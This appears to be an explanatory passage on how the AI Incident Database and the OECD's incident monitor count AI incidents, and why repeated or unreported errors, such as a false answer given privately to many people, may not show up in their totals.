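Voluntary databases record some of the rest. If a new case involves the same system, causes and harms as an earlier incident, the AI Incident Database lists it as a "variant" of that incident, so its incident count doesn't show how many people an error reached. The database accepts variants that nobody has reported elsewhere. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, instead collects its cases from news reports. If thousands of people privately receive the same false answer and no journalist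 reports it, the OECD's monitor won't include it.
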